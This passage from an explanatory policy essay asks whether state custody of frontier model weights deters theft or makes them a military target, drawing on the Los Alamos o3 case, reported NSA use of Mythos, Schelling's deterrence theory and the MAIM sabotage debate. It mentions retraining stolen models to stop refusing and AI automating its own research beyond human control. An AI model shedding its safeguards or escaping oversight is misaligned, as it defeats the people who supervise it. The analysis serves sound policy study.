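# Does state custody of AI model weights deter theft or make them a military target?

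## What it means for a state to hold a model's weights

A state has custody of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, when it physically holds or controls a copy of them. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The leading companies, known as frontier labs, are mostly American and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments want more say over these companies' models, partly because the models have become so good at finding flaws in software. One way to get it could be for the state to hold the weights itself.

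People disagree about how state custody would affect the risk of attack. A foreign intelligence service might hesitate to steal a model from the United States government even if it would readily steal one from a company in San Francisco. Or it might take the government's interest as proof that the model is a strategic weapon, worth stealing and perhaps destroying. Or custody might make little difference, because attackers are drawn by what the model can do. China is the most important rival in this debate.

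### The weights and why anyone would copy them

A large language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them, first on trillions of words and then through many rounds of practice on tasks, until the outputs are good. They hold most of what a lab has paid for in training.

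Producing a model is expensive because it takes months of work by researchers and huge clusters of chips, but the product is a file. Labs mostly keep the size of their models secret, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Whoever has the weights still needs compatible software and enough specialized chips to run the model, so a country short of chips could not offer a stolen model to millions of users. It could still run the model for its own hackers or weapons scientists, and it would escape the controls on ordinary customers. Their requests go through the company's servers, so the company can log them, refuse them or close the account. Someone with a private copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The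 main limit on a stolen model's value is that it becomes outdated, and the thief has neither the people nor most of the methods that will produce next year's model.

Stealing weights also differs from stealing a warhead because the owner still has the weights afterwards and may never notice the theft. An owner who does notice can't undo the theft, since nobody could check that the thief had deleted every copy. The owner loses exclusive access to the model, and with it some or all of any lead over rivals.

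When a company gives the state a copy of its model's weights, it normally keeps its own. A thief who is afraid of the government can then try to steal the company's copy instead. State custody protects that copy only if the government's threats against thieves cover it too.

### From access to ownership

State access, in which officials use or test a model while the company keeps the weights, is not custody. For example, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, evaluate models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

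A state has custody of a model's weights when it keeps a copy on a classified network, even if the company still owns the model and only licenses it to the government. Government-run facilities are harder to classify. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists secure facilities for selected models among the steps that could come well before any takeover of a company. The state has custody if government staff decide who can access the servers, regardless of who owns the model, but not if a lab merely rents space on a guarded federal site and controls access itself. When a cloud company runs classified servers for the government, custody likewise depends on whose orders the company follows.

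The most extreme arrangements are a national project, in which the state gathers researchers and chips into one program (some have proposed this for the United States), and nationalization, in which it takes over an existing lab. Both give the state custody of the weights more or less automatically. But people use "nationalization" loosely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a free-market critique, distinguishes a "hard" form, outright government ownership, from a "soft" form consisting of equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Physical control is what matters for theft, and shareholding is an unreliable guide to it, because a government can own a tenth of a lab's shares without holding its weights, or hold the weights without owning any shares.

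### A working example at Los Alamos

The clearest American case of custody is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs and still works on the country's nuclear arsenal. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described the plan as a joint effort with Microsoft to serve researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

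According to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The model was then among the company's best. Scientists first used it for a wide range of research. By 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported, o3 was running on a classified network for national security work. Such work on Venado includes studying how plutonium ages. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for such purposes on a government machine of this kind.

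This clearly meets the definition. The copy is on a government computer inside a government network, and OpenAI presumably cannot switch it off from outside. No law compelled the transfer, and the government did not take a stake in the company to get it.

However, keeping o3 at a nuclear weapons laboratory is a weak test of how custody affects thieves. The model is several generations old by December 2026, and nobody would break into such a laboratory to copy it. An intruder would probably care more about what the weapons scientists had asked it.

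### The National Security Agency and Mythos

A thief in 2026 would want a model more like Anthropic's Mythos, and the government's hold on that model is much less clear. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, because of its skill at hacking, restricted it to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. The same month, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported from two sources that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, was using it. At the time, the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

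The NSA's use of Mythos seems to have moved from defense toward offense. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the agency started with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations with help from Anthropic's engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* gives the Financial Times's figure of roughly six engineers working inside the agency. It was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation. In August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that the agency had permission to use several versions experimentally, and that its staff were testing American military networks and looking for weak points in the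 infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

None of these reports establishes where the weights are stored. An episode in June suggests that the agency's access to at least the newest version depended on terms that others set. On 12 June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) then reported that some of the agency's analysts had also lost access to Mythos 5, though they may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

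So in trying to keep the model from foreigners, one part of the government took it away from another. That should not happen to an agency with full custody of the weights. The NSA's loss of Mythos therefore suggests that it lacked full custody, but doesn't prove it. Defense One reports one official's account that the agency's testers lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, and an agency can lose permission to use a model while still holding its weights. Still, on the public record, the NSA appears to have had access to Mythos rather than custody, except perhaps of some older versions. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

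A state can evidently use a model against its rivals, and can order its maker to withdraw it, without holding the weights. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who holds them. A Chinese analyst who reads that American spies are using Mythos to search Chinese infrastructure has no obvious way to tell whether the weights are on a government server or a company's, and may not think the difference matters.

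### American policy in December 2026

The main federal instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

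The whole scheme is voluntary, and under its text the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. It requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections around the government's access. It neither requires nor forbids labs to hand over their weights, so a developer could in principle meet its terms by the Los Alamos route, with a copy on a government machine.

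Outsiders cannot check which route the labs have taken. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the detailed framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it, and the capability thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret. Officials finalized the text in August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

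No American administration has nationalized a frontier lab, but R Street cites reports of preliminary discussions between officials and labs about federal shareholdings, and Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for public ownership of half of each large AI company. The Cairo Review expects labs to stay private but come to resemble defense contractors, with security clearances, classified work and government priority in a crisis. RUSI treats the June letter as a reminder that the government can also command what companies now offer voluntarily. But the government can have leverage over a company without possessing its weights, which the frontier labs still appear to hold.

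### What a rival might do, and what might stop it

A hostile government has four broad options, and custody need not affect them all in the same way. It can spy to learn what a model can do, how the lab trained it, or what the customer uses it for, without taking the model itself. It can steal the weights. It can covertly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting training data or damaging chips or cooling equipment. Or it can openly use force, such as by firing missiles at a data center. A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

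Spying and theft give the attacker something without stopping the owner from using the model, so they cannot substitute for sabotage or strikes, which deprive the owner of something. A government that wants to catch up has reason to steal the weights, but one that fears being left behind for good might still feel unsafe after doing so. Even then, the weights themselves are a poor target for a bomb because the owner can restore them from a backup elsewhere. The buildings, chips and power supply are much harder to replace, so the claim that state custody makes weights a military target is mostly a claim about the places that house them.

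A defender who finds an intruder in a lab's network often can't tell at first whether the intruder is there to read email, copy the weights or plant something that will ruin a training run. A defender who assumes the worst may respond to espionage as if it were sabotage.

There are two ways to deter any of this. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. For weights, that means isolated networks, few people with access, and limits on how fast data can leave the building. A cap of one megabit per second would stretch the four-and-a-half-hour copy above to about six months. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards, such as sanctions, indictments, a counter-hack or military force. It depends on attribution, meaning that the victim can establish who did it and is willing to say so, and on the attacker believing beforehand that retaliation will follow. Denial depends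 on neither, so it can stop attackers who are never identified.

The claim that robbing a state is riskier than robbing a company concerns deterrence by punishment. Custody usually also affects denial, meaning how hard the weights are to steal. At Los Alamos, the weights came under the government's protection in May 2025 and were on a classified network by late August, so if nobody ever steals them, the reason may be the network rather than fear of punishment. A company could in principle build comparable defenses without state custody.

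Government networks are also vulnerable. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, in an authorized test with intelligence agencies, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official cautioned that finding a flaw in that time is not the same as exploiting it (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Even on the official's account, moving weights onto a classified network protects them from theft less than the word "classified" suggests, at least until someone fixes the vulnerabilities the test found.

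## The case that state custody deters theft

The argument for deterrence is that stealing weights from state custody means attacking the state. A government can decide how much it cares when a foreign hacker copies weights from a company, but its leaders would look weak if they ignored a break-in to its own computers. They can also retaliate in ways that no company can. An intelligence service that understands this should be more reluctant to try.

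People who want the state to run or secure frontier AI mostly argue that the government would guard the weights better. That is an argument for deterrence by denial, though they rarely call it deterrence.

### What advocates of state control argue

The best-known proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. He expected something more like a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government than outright nationalization. The government would deal with the labs much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred core researchers would move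 to a secure site. He thought security was almost reason enough for the project on its own, because a private company probably couldn't keep its weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became China's top priority.

Aschenbrenner's chapter on security in *Situational Awareness*, "Lock Down the Labs", is nearly all about protection. He wanted data centers disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need extreme vetting and would work in rooms built for classified material, and the NSA or a similar body would keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The same rules would apply to the computers that run the finished model for users, since they also hold the weights. He cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still take the weights after an all-out private effort to secure them, and that only something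 like a government project would bring the odds below 10%. He also admitted that the government's own record is imperfect, and his examples of foreign spying include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

The only punishment in that chapter is the threat of prison for insiders who leak. That threat matters because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or pressure an employee instead of hacking. But prosecutors don't need state custody to go after insiders, and had already charged a Google employee with taking AI code. The threat of prison also deters the leaker much more than the government that receives the secrets.

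Aschenbrenner came closest to the argument about punishing a state in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if the United States were about to pull decisively ahead, China would have an enormous incentive to destroy the American data center. The United States would then have to protect its data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation, as it had once protected West Berlin. He called this a terrible option and granted that China might find ways to attack a data center without being identified. His argument also concerns missiles rather than theft, and hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over stolen weights.

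The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most official call for a national project. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the firm Gladstone AI, cites this recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essays as signs of growing demand for government involvement.

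The commissioners' recommendation doesn't mention theft or reprisals. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), based on an interview with two of the commissioners, describes the aim as getting to AGI first. Such contracts also wouldn't necessarily give the government custody.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold proposes less than a full Manhattan Project, which he thinks may be unnecessary. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety evaluations and some transparency for intermediate ones. He would keep the most dangerous models in government-audited data centers staffed by people with security clearances, and classify these models as state secrets under a new system. Arnold wants to prevent theft rather than rely on indicting spies, which he calls reactive because it happens after they have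 got in.

Arnold's plan could leave the weights with the company, so it isn't strictly state custody. But it might provide some of the same deterrence, because anyone who copied a classified model would be stealing a state secret, no matter who owned the server.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that companies lack the government's tools and authorities against state hackers. It proposes shared intelligence, security guidance and official status as critical infrastructure (systems on which a society depends), but not punishment for the hackers.

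None of these advocates argues outright that a thief would be more afraid to rob the state than to rob a company. Anyone making that argument has to build it from older work on deterrence, and the best source is Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966).

### Why a state has to defend California

Thomas Schelling was an economist who wrote about threats and bargaining in the Cold War. "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, starts from the observation that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, while plenty of people doubted they would fight for France. A country hardly needs to announce that it will defend its own territory. To protect somewhere else, it has to persuade its rivals that it would really fight, even though its leaders might prefer not to when the time came.

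He explains this partly by reputation. If the United States let the Soviets have California, it could not convince them that it would fight for Texas. The credibility of each threat depends on the others. Much of deterrence abroad therefore means getting a rival to treat some distant place as if it were California, so that giving it up would cast doubt on the country's other commitments.

Schelling applied the same idea to weapons. Some people in his day worried that an enemy who would never dare to attack American missiles on American soil might attack them on ships at sea, and he thought they had a point. He remarked that Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by the government on Taiwan, could not become part of California, but weapons could be moved to California.

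By taking custody of a model's weights, a government could put them in the same class as warhead designs instead of commercial secrets, which foreign spies steal all the time. Suppose China then copied a model from Los Alamos and the United States did nothing. Chinese leaders might wonder what else they could take from a nuclear weapons laboratory. American leaders would know this, so they would have a reason to respond even if the model itself wasn't worth fighting over.

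One problem with the analogy is that several of the leading labs are already in California. Bombing a lab in San Francisco would be an attack on American soil whoever owned the servers, so state custody would add little to the deterrence of open force there. It might do more to deter theft, because a hacker doesn't visibly cross a border, so the boundary that matters is between government and private networks. Schelling's contrast was mostly about territory, so it is only a reasonable guess that leaders would feel the same way about a network.

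### The tripwire

West Berlin was Schelling's best example of a place that the United States had made into a California. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and its 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, had no chance of stopping the Soviet army. But they could die, he wrote, "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". By using them as a tripwire, the United States had left itself no graceful exit, and the Soviets had to decide whether to start a war.

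State custody could similarly limit a government's freedom to ignore a theft. A president can leave the robbery of a company to the police, but would find it harder to ignore a break-in at a classified facility, because Congress, the press and allies would ask how the government intended to respond. A rival that foresaw this pressure would have to choose between leaving the weights alone and starting a confrontation.

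But model weights deter attack less well than a garrison does. Everyone would have known if the Soviets had killed 7,000 Americans, whereas a thief can copy weights without hurting anyone and perhaps without leaving a trace. Even a government that discovers the theft may keep quiet, to avoid embarrassment or to hide how it found out. The thief then can't tell whether the United States backed down or never noticed, so doing nothing harms its reputation less. Schelling thought deterrence usually fails because someone finds an option like this that the other side has neglected to close off.

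Scholars disagree about whether tripwires work even with real soldiers. Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that small deployments do not deter aggression, and they say in War on the Rocks' *Tripped Up About Tripwires* that Schelling was wrong. Slack disagrees, arguing in a University of Chicago dissertation that even a small force can oblige a state to keep its promise to an ally, because nationalism makes it hard for the state to abandon its own troops and both sides know it.

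Either way, the comparison with soldiers weakens the case that custody deters theft. Reiter and Poast describe the traditional reasoning that politicians can find excuses to break a treaty, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938, but would find it much harder to do nothing after an enemy had killed Americans. Inaction would probably be easier to excuse after the theft of a file. If Slack is right about soldiers, custody might still deter some theft, but only to the extent that a stolen file would anger the public.

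### What a state can do to a thief

A company that discovers a foreign intelligence service in its network can remove the intruder, publish what it knows, sue, and call the FBI, but American law generally forbids the company to hack back. A government can impose sanctions on officials of the country that stole the model and on any firm that uses it. It can also expel diplomats, sabotage the computers that run the copy, or, in an extreme case, use force.

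This range of options helps make a threat believable. Schelling pointed out that a threat can fail because it is too large, as when a government sends tanks against rioters who doubt that the crews will fire. A government that can choose between expelling ten diplomats and crippling a data center is more likely to have a penalty it would carry out.

The government can also do all of this on a company's behalf, so the argument works only if custody makes the government more willing or better able to act. Custody might make it better able, because the records of the break-in would be on the government's own servers and its investigators wouldn't depend on a company worried about its customers and share price. Officials whose own agency had lost the weights might also push harder for a response, though they might equally try to conceal the theft.

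The threat of punishment would have to prevent the theft before it happened. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from compellence, which makes someone act, and he thought compellence was usually harder. Demanding that China delete a stolen model would be compellence, and it would be especially unlikely to work because nobody could check that China had complied. The only real benefit of retaliating would be to protect the next model and the government's other secrets. A president in the middle of trade talks could easily decide that this wasn't worth the trouble, and a rival could predict that decision.

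### Whether anyone would believe the threat

None of the proposals above includes a stated threat against a government that steals weights from the United States. A rival would have to infer one, and has good reasons not to. Governments constantly spy on each other's networks, and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weak points in China's infrastructure. The United States can't plausibly threaten a severe response to something it does itself. Beijing will also know roughly what to expect from past American reactions to break-ins at federal agencies.

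Schelling's account makes this objection stronger. He observed that every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, since no country goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across the border. An opponent can work just under the threshold and slowly raise it, like a child who has been told not to go in the water and starts by dangling his feet. This tactic suits hackers, who could begin by reading the email of a laboratory's researchers, then map its network, then copy an old model such as o3, and only then take the current one. No step would look much worse than the one before.

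One reply is that the government could declare in advance that it will not treat copying the weights of certain models from its computers as ordinary espionage, and say what kind of response would follow. Schelling discussed a similar case, the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defense of Taiwan. In his reading, the resolution and the accompanying treaty created a new obligation, because the United States could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of prestige. Congress and the president could in principle make a similar commitment about weights.

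Rivals would believe the red line only if it were narrow. Schelling warned that if Congress passed such a resolution for every small thing it wanted rivals to leave alone, it would "cheapen the currency". A declaration that covered every model on a government server would be an obvious bluff, but rivals might believe one that covered only a few of the most capable models.

The commitment would also have to be clear. The Western powers had a firm commitment to West Berlin, which had definite borders and their own troops inside. Their commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, so they could decide that it didn't require them to use force when the Berlin Wall went up. A ban on copying the weights of named models leaves a government less room to decide that it needn't respond than a ban on "interfering with American AI".

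A declaration would do less to meet another of Schelling's conditions, that a threat must come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" only works if the other person believes that standing still is safe. Chinese leaders have less to gain from not stealing a model if they expect the United States to use it against them either way. The more a government uses the weights in its custody for hacking or weapons research, the harder it is to offer that assurance.

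Even a good red line doesn't obviously require custody. The president could draw the same line around Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, and would probably have to in order to protect the companies' own copies. But a rival may take the line more seriously when it protects a government facility. Schelling noted that a tripwire often marks out the forbidden ground as well as guarding it, and a classified network is easier to mark out than a commercial cloud with thousands of employees and customers. Custody therefore has some deterrent value of its own, provided that the United States treats a break-in at an agency as more serious than one at a company.

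## The case that state custody makes the weights a military target

If the United States threatens retaliation over a few named models, it also reveals which models it values most. A rival could respond by leaving them alone. But it could also conclude that the United States expects these models to determine which country dominates the other, and decide that it must stop the work while it still can.

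*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), makes the best-known argument that rivals would try to stop a government that seeks dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. A government can take custody of a model without seeking dominance, so their argument fits some kinds of custody much better than others.

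### Dangerous whether it works or not

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the United States is about to build it and no other country is close. If the Americans can control it, they may soon have weapons that leave China and Russia at their mercy. If they can't, the AI itself may endanger everyone. Chinese leaders would have reason to fear for their country's survival in either case, so they might rather disable the project than wait to find out. American promises of restraint would be worth little, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks American readers to consider how Washington would respond if Beijing were about to build superintelligence first.

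The leading country might not need a big initial lead to become dominant. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one. People would also supervise the research less, which would make them more likely to lose control of the result.

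Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The resemblance is loose, because nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each country threatens to sabotage the other's AI project before it is finished. This is mostly deterrence by denial, and its main target is the country with the best AI. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it doesn't depend on attribution, since a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start one, whoever the saboteur is.

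### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks from least to most escalatory. Espionage comes first and shows a rival how far a project has got and where it is vulnerable. Covert sabotage is next, in which insiders or hackers interfere with training so that the model turns out worse than its makers expected. Overt cyberattacks are third and visibly disrupt data centers or their power and cooling. Physical attacks on data centers are fourth, though they thought these would probably be unnecessary. Broader hostilities come last and include threats against targets unrelated to AI.

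Stealing weights doesn't fit neatly on this ladder, since a thief leaves the owner's project intact. But theft could serve the same aim of preventing a monopoly, because a rival with its own copy is less likely to end up at the owner's mercy. A frightened government might therefore see theft as a milder alternative to sabotage.

An escalation ladder is supposed to give the other side a chance to back down before things get worse. The attacker may also need to try the lower rungs to find out whether the higher ones are necessary, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that speaks only for its author and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. A severe American red line around stolen weights would interfere with this. China might copy a model as a limited step and find that the United States treated it as a major attack. If China expected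 severe punishment anyway, it could also skip theft and go straight to something more effective.

### The compound in the desert

Hendrycks and his co-authors object to the "Manhattan Project" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. They picture the government sending chips and leading researchers to a compound in the American desert, with the declared aim of building superintelligence first. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and a rival could attack it before the researchers finished. They don't believe China would wait to learn whether the United States had won or had lost control of its AI.

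They expect an open attempt to gain a monopoly to provoke an attack if it takes place at a site where an attack could end it. They don't object to the desert location itself, since they recommend building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to be able to see into each other's projects, and they don't say that a government makes a model dangerous by holding its weights. The commission's plan was a race to acquire the technology, so it came close to announcing an attempt at monopoly. A government that merely stored a finished model on a classified computer would not be making such an attempt, although a rival might have trouble telling the difference.

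### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume the premises of the case for racing, without claiming they are true, and work out what else would follow.

The argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene in time. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. The argument also assumes that governments act rationally, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

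An American leader who accepts these premises has a reason to race, but a Chinese leader who accepts them has a reason to attack the American project early, before it is too late. All-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but its leaders might still gamble on a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the United States would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war. This is modest evidence, because the players did not risk losing real cities.

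They see three ways the United States could race without much risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no Chinese competitor to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard with so much construction, electricity and equipment involved. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

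Instead, they want both countries to agree not to build superintelligence, with some way to verify compliance. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, China should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the United States will too. An official American program to get there first would push China's estimate of that chance toward zero.

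### If the weights are too safe to steal

Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma. If spies can get into an American project, its rivals can steal the results and keep pace, but if they can't, the rivals may attack. The security measures that would keep spies out, such as isolated networks and close surveillance of staff, would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

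Several other writers agree that a rival has less reason to attack if it can steal the weights. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that the United States may never get far enough ahead to frighten China if China can keep stealing models even after AI has begun to speed up AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a standoff based on sabotage needs security that keeps out terrorists but not rival governments.

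The argument for custody has a serious problem. If custody prevents theft, through better protection or fear of punishment, it removes an option that a frightened rival might have settled for instead of attacking.

But Katzke and Futerman overstate how stark the choice between theft and attack is. If China were shut out of American networks, it could still expect its own researchers to catch up, or fear of the American response could deter it from attacking. Theft might not reassure it much either, because, as Delaney notes, a country with fewer chips might not keep up even with the same models. So better security makes an attack more attractive only to a government that already fears a decisive American advantage and sees no other way to avoid it.

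### Would the advantage be decisive?

Both arguments therefore depend on how big an advantage AI could give, and how quickly. Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND doubts that the advantage would arrive suddenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and factories would need time to make things, so no single moment would give one country absolute power over another. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise compares the competition to a marathon to spread AI through the economy, rather than a sprint to invent it. NIPP (2026), a defense think tank, sees AI as a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and sees countries competing mainly over chips, factories and talent.

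Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a large arsenal, partly because the owner can keep its command systems off outside networks. If an attempt missed a few dozen warheads, the owner could use them to destroy the attacker's cities.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart. AI that recursively improves itself could turn those months into an unbridgeable gap. Responding partly to this critique, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Their argument is a good reason for a government to worry, but it is much weaker as evidence that the gap would open.

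A rival's decision would depend on what its leaders believed, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Gradual progress could still alarm them. Katzke and Futerman note that if one country pulled steadily ahead, the others would see defeat coming and could intervene well before it happened. They think such a lead is less likely, however, because gradual advances tend to spread across borders.

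### Knowing when to attack

Even a government that believed all this would have to judge when an American project had become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, who wants military-grade security for the riskiest models, explains the difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much as either. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.

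Arnold worries that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or that they might miss a real one. If both sides think missing such an effort would be fatal, each will feel pressure to strike first. Spying more closely may not help, since the target can't easily tell whether a spy is there to monitor the work or steal it.

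Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these are dangers but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think a recursion would probably take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need inspections before it could make the threat meant to produce them. In any case, Hendrycks and Khoja are defending MAIM as a policy, and they accept that a rival might attack by mistake.

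Custody could make such a mistake more likely. Satellites can show the buildings and power lines at a government site, but not which model is in training or how good it is. Companies release most of their models, so foreigners can test them. If the government kept the best models in classified facilities, China would still know that important work was under way, but would know less about how close that work was to becoming a threat.

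The critics also find the red lines vague. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the main one. According to the MIRI essay, this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. AI already helps with research, and its share can grow gradually, so there may be no clear point when a country crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. But rivals may have had many other reasons to leave the grid alone.

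A rival that can't measure a model's capability might choose a threshold for attacking that is easier to observe, such as a government takeover of a leading lab. A takeover would have a date, a budget and perhaps visible physical security. This is speculative, but it is one way that custody itself, rather than the model's capability, might come to trigger an attack.

### Whether an attack would work

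*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is RAND's fullest criticism of MAIM. As Mazarr recounts the argument, neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. If they adopted MAIM anyway, they would watch each other with growing paranoia, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

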